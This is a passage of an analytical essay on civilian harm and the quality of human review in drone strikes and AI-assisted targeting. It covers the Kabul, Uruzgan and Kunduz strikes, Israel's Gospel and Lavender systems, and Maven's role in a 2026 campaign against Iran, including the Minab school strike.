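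McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that his people had been under "extreme time pressure". Both can be true, because they had eight hours to watch the car but had not spent days learning what was normal for the people around it. According to one person Khan cites from the inquiry, new intelligence near the end suggested that the attack would come the following day instead. The team still worried about losing the target. They fired at 4:53 pm, when the car was parked inside a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport.

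Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, but nobody noticed in time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Khan reports that a separate CIA drone also observed children moments before impact. The teams operating the military drones could give the strike cell context only through a chat system, much as the Florida analysts had in 2010.

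Said warned against generalising from a strike made in such unusual conditions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike raises questions about the whole programme's methods. The Uruzgan case supports that argument, since people there misread ordinary behaviour similarly. But, as with the air defence accidents, two notorious failures do not show how often crews judge correctly.

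People chose both targets, so having a person decide is clearly not enough to protect civilians. Software would not necessarily have done better. A program trained on the analysts' suspicions might also have treated water containers as bombs. A narrower tool that only marked people on the video might have drawn attention to the child, if someone had been watching for its alerts.

### Commanders who watch the video

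The Uruzgan video also reached headquarters at Kandahar and Bagram. Live video can tempt a senior officer to make a decision that mission command would leave to the person on the spot. The officer sees the same video as the crew but may not have heard the radio intercepts or the ground commander's reasons for waiting.

At Uruzgan the ground commander wanted the vehicles to come closer before he acted. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the special operations task force at Bagram, walked into his operations centre that morning and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy defended the decision to wait. Benton disagreed, and at 8:20 he telephoned the commander at Kandahar, who had just woken up. Benton gave no direct order, but the Kandahar commander testified that "his guidance was to put lethal fires on them". Benton said he had seen empty roads with no villages nearby and thought it better to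 strike before the enemy reached the troops.

Colonel Benton used a video feed to press for a decision that belonged to an officer at the scene. The helicopters attacked 26 minutes after his call, though the timing alone does not prove that the call caused the strike. If his pressure determined the decision, he displaced that officer's judgment without any automation.

Commanders can overrule crews in cockpits too. In September 2009 the pilots of two American F-15s saw crowds around two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. They proposed flying low to scatter the people, but a German commander at a base ten kilometres away rejected this and cleared them to attack. The bombs killed at least 60 civilians, and by some estimates more than 140.

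Watching a video feed can also make officers passive. For most of the night at Uruzgan, the officer in charge of the Kandahar operations centre was a captain three weeks into the job. He followed the video and acknowledged reports, but did not wake his superiors. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale.

### Persistence, safety and time to consult

Remote crews still have advantages, including endurance. The gunship over Uruzgan had five minutes of fuel left when its commander pressed for permission to fire, whereas the Predator could stay for hours. A crew that can stay has less reason to rush an attack. The Kabul team could also stay, but it feared losing the car in a crowded city.

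The Nevada crew were also in no physical danger, which should make it easier to hold fire, but they worried about the soldiers at Khod. The pilot told investigators that he had treated the vehicles as a possible attack because this was "the most conservative call", meaning the one that best protected the troops. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, took a conservative call to mean not shooting. Askonas and Howard write that remote crews care about no mission more than supporting troops under attack. Such commitment counters the complaint that remote crews are indifferent gamers, but it can make a crew too ready to see a threat.

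Time to consult helps only if someone uses it. At Uruzgan, the headquarters did not call in its military lawyer until about eight o'clock, more than two hours after the first report of a child. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan that included training to counter this bias. These remedies would also be useful in a cockpit or a headquarters.

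The advantages also depend on the kind of aircraft. Jacquelyn Schneider writes in a Hoover Institution article that cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles now dominate the battlefields in Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The pilot of a small quadcopter also works by remote control, but he may be within range of enemy guns and have only minutes of battery left, so he lacks the safety and time that a Reaper crew has.

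## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, their forces used targeting software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Israel had used similar software in Gaza in May 2021 and again in the war that began there in October 2023. Both militaries say that people approved the strikes, so the dispute is more about whether those people gave their approvals much thought than about whether software replaced them.

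### From raw data to a strike order

The American software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took it over, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what Maven does now, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

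The first step is **data fusion**, in which Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and database records on one map. For example, a radar might switch on near an Iranian port, a satellite might photograph a truck there an hour later, and an old record might list an air defence unit at the same address. The software has to work out whether these all refer to the same thing. If it links them wrongly, it attaches the radar signal and the air defence record to an unrelated truck.

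**Detection** models mark objects in the images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Newer models may do much better. But a school and a barracks can look alike from above, so a building's label often comes mainly from sources other than image recognition, which may include a record somebody wrote years ago.

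A commander can next ask Maven for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. The system then proposes which unit should strike, with what weapon and from which direction. Stanley said commanders once had to consult eight or nine systems for this and can now choose a target and a strike package by clicking on one screen.

People still approve strikes, and Pentagon policy requires them to select every target. According to Defense One, the staff work resembles that for the strike on the truck, but planners start with a database of thousands of possible targets, which they turn into a war plan and then into orders. After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

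Much of the work Maven saves is clerical, such as copying a target from one system into another. Joining the systems prevents copying errors, but it also removes an occasion for the analyst to look at the target again.

### The language model's part

The Pentagon added Anthropic's language model, Claude, to Maven in late 2024. There are conflicting accounts of what it did in Iran. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One calls it an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to operate, and points out that several of those parts are older than any large language model.

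Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If an officer types a request for every missile site on the coast and Claude turns it into a database search, one writer could credit the list to Claude and another to Maven. The distinction would matter if Claude's summary left out something the officer needed, such as the age of a record. Nobody outside the military seems able to check this. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

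Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, argues that the argument over Claude drew attention away from Maven, the system on which the targeting ran.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used one program, the Gospel, to recommend buildings to attack and another, Lavender, to mark people. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call.

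Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. In November 2023 the military described the Gospel as a system that recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A complete match would not show that analysts were checking the recommendations, since they would also reach one by approving every recommendation without examining it.

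Abraham's article on Lavender, published in April 2024, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man, because the militants' armed wings have no women.

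At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those names were wrong. Checking the sex of each target would catch the women among them but pass every man the program had mistaken for a militant. More time would have helped only if the officers had also checked something else, such as whether a phone had changed hands.

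The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. A program that combines sources and produces a score might fit both descriptions of the software, but the two accounts of how targets were checked cannot both be true of the same strikes. Anonymous officers may want to shift responsibility to a machine or to their superiors, and the military has a reputation to defend. Logs of the reviews could help establish which account is accurate, but the military does not appear to have published any.

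Later reporting placed more of the blame on limits that commanders had chosen. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that Israel's military leaders had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. They issued the order on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Abraham's sources said that people also chose the score above which Lavender marked someone. When the army defined a militant more loosely, they said, the program began to pick out police and civil defence workers.

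On this evidence, better software would have prevented only some of the deaths. Even perfect identification would not have protected a junior fighter's neighbours, because the army considered it lawful for an officer to bomb him at home. The software and the limits on civilian deaths still have to be judged together, because a permissive limit does far more harm when it applies to tens of thousands of names than when analysts supply 50 targets a year.

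### The pace of the campaign against Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He added that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If he is right, software did not displace the people who approved strikes, but his statement does not show how long they had to decide or what they looked at.

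American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, according to a White House count that Klare cites. By July, O'Connor writes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, though the war was not over. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Software can always rank the remaining targets, but the ranking does not replace the judgment of whether any of them is worth a missile or whether more strikes will end the war.

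### How long a reviewer had

At 1,000 targets in a day, a single reviewer who never paused would have had about 86 seconds for each. If several reviewers worked at once on different targets, that time would be multiplied by the number of reviewers.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | First day (1,000 targets) | Average day (342 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
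| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

A staff of 20 split into two 12-hour shifts would have ten people on duty at a time, which would leave 14 minutes of one reviewer's time per target on the first day. If Israeli forces struck some of the 1,000 targets, the American reviewers had more time for each of the rest.

Adding analysts does not give the officer who approves the targets more time. A hundred analysts could spend over two hours on each of 1,000 targets, but if one officer had to approve them all, she would still have 86 seconds for each. She would have to trust the analysts' work or approve the targets in batches.

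More seriously, this arithmetic assumes that the reviews took place on the day of the strikes. Most armed forces prepare fixed targets long before a war, and Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the campaign. If 20 analysts had worked on 1,000 targets for 60 eight-hour days, they would have had 9.6 hours for each, and the pace on 28 February would have had little effect on how well they chose.

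When target records are prepared early, someone has to confirm later that nothing has changed. If rechecking a record took an hour, the same 20 analysts could recheck 1,000 records in just over six working days, but 13,000 would take them 81. Early preparation also does little for targets that appear during the war, such as a missile launcher on the move. For those, the time available depends on the pace of the fighting.

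A proper calculation would need figures that do not appear to be public, including the numbers of lawyers, analysts who validated targets and officers who could approve a strike, the length of their shifts, and the share of the first day's targets approved before the war began. ProPublica reported that Central Command's team of advisers on civilian harm had ten people before the Trump administration's cuts and one afterwards, and that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Even five such advisers on duty around the clock would have had about seven minutes for each target on the first day.

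### The strike on the school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Revolutionary Guards' navy used other buildings on the same block, and Just Security calls those buildings a lawful target.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Yuan, 2026). The American target record still described a military site.

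An analyst questioned that record in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that no one acted on this partly because systems did not exchange information. Kaine writes that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If so, officials confirmed the record several times without looking at a recent picture, or looked at one and missed what it showed.

There was another chance to update the target data just before the war. Yuan relays that two target databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts gave priority to missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Records for many lesser targets were up to ten years old. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites two sources who said senior commanders bypassed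 the warnings for "expediency". Central Command then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

The most specific claims about Maven come from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises them. According to these sources, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made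 the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the review.

Estimates of the death toll differ. A United Nations mission counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Yeung's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026). EconoTimes gives the mission's figure as 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all, and Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Part of the confusion may come from state media giving 168 as the number of children killed, while a separate UN communication in July gave it as the total death toll.

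### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has published no findings. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that a strike had hit the school site. Cohen reports that within a week analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which establish what a strike hit. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An official told Cohen that an independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, but they were still secret when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

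The UN mission's report, published in September, concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). Anzalone quotes the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes a different crime, making a civilian object the object of an attack. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly.

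The finding that the missiles were aimed at the building is compatible with the reports of an outdated record, because a missile can hit the building an officer selected even if the officer was wrong about what it was. In that case, the legal question depends largely on what people knew and whether they took feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes how hard it is to prove intent in such cases, but identifies signs of serious violations of the duty to take precautions.

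### Database error or excessive speed

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake at Minab, and that it probably reflected a common human error in war. A very similar sequence of events occurred without Maven in May 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that databases had not recorded the embassy's move three years earlier, and that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target before the strike.

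The dates also support this reading. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and an analyst had questioned it nearly seven years before the strike. If someone had corrected it in 2019, reviewers would not have needed more than 86 seconds, because there would have been no error to catch.

Defense One argues, by contrast, that Maven moved targets from generation to selection faster than people could validate them. Feldstein likewise thinks that operators have too little time to review the intelligence, so mistakes will follow. The strongest evidence is that the warnings were reportedly bypassed out of haste. Commanders wanted many targets ready at the start of the war, and analysts had time to update only the most urgent ones.

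That evidence shows that commanders wanted targets faster than staff checked them, but not that software created the demand. Commanders without Maven might have been in just as much of a hurry. They might also have produced a shorter list and left a low-priority building beside a minor naval base until someone had time to check it. To test this, investigators would need to know how many targets Central Command's earlier plans contained for the first day, and whether the school was among them.

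The case is not a clear example of automation bias. If the reports are right, officers ignored a computer warning that the records were old but accepted a computer recommendation to strike. Their own wish to move quickly would explain both choices. The warning may also have been too general to be useful. A notice that applies to thousands of Iranian records does not show which one describes a school, and people who see the same notice everywhere learn to click past it.

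Both readings can therefore be partly true. An old human error put the school in the database, and haste removed the last good chance to catch the error. Maven's recommendation may have made an unchecked record look like a fresh finding, though only the unpublished inquiry could confirm that. A simple program could also have helped by listing every target whose record was older than its newest satellite image, starting with those near houses or playgrounds. Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm who has advised the Pentagon, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

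### Records that would show whether review was real

Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Investigators could not tell from a signature alone whether this had happened, so they would need other records.

| Record | Sign of real review | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Officers reject about as many targets as later checks find wrong | A low rate is correct if the recommendations are good |
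| Time per target | Doubtful or populated sites take longer | An image can be open on a screen while nobody looks at it |
| Changes made | Officers move the aim point, choose a smaller weapon or wait until night | Some changes only reflect which aircraft or weapons are available |
| Errors caught | Reviewers find wrong records, including ones planted as a test | The count means little without an estimate of the errors missed |
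| Warnings bypassed | A named officer gives a reason for each target | One reason can be copied across a whole list |
| Analysts' objections | Each objection has an answer on file before the next validation | Analysts may stop objecting if nobody listens |

An average review time would not show how long reviewers spent on each target. On the first day, 20 reviewers could have averaged 29 minutes per target by spending four and a half hours on each of 100 targets and two minutes on each of the other 900. Investigators would want to know which group the school was in.

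The rejection rate alone doesn't show how well officers catch errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officers reject 20. If 18 of those 20 were legitimate targets, the officers caught only two of the 50 errors. To measure how many errors officers miss, someone has to examine a random sample of the targets they approved, including strikes that nobody has complained about. Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. The third stage of the damage assessment at Minab would have been such a check.
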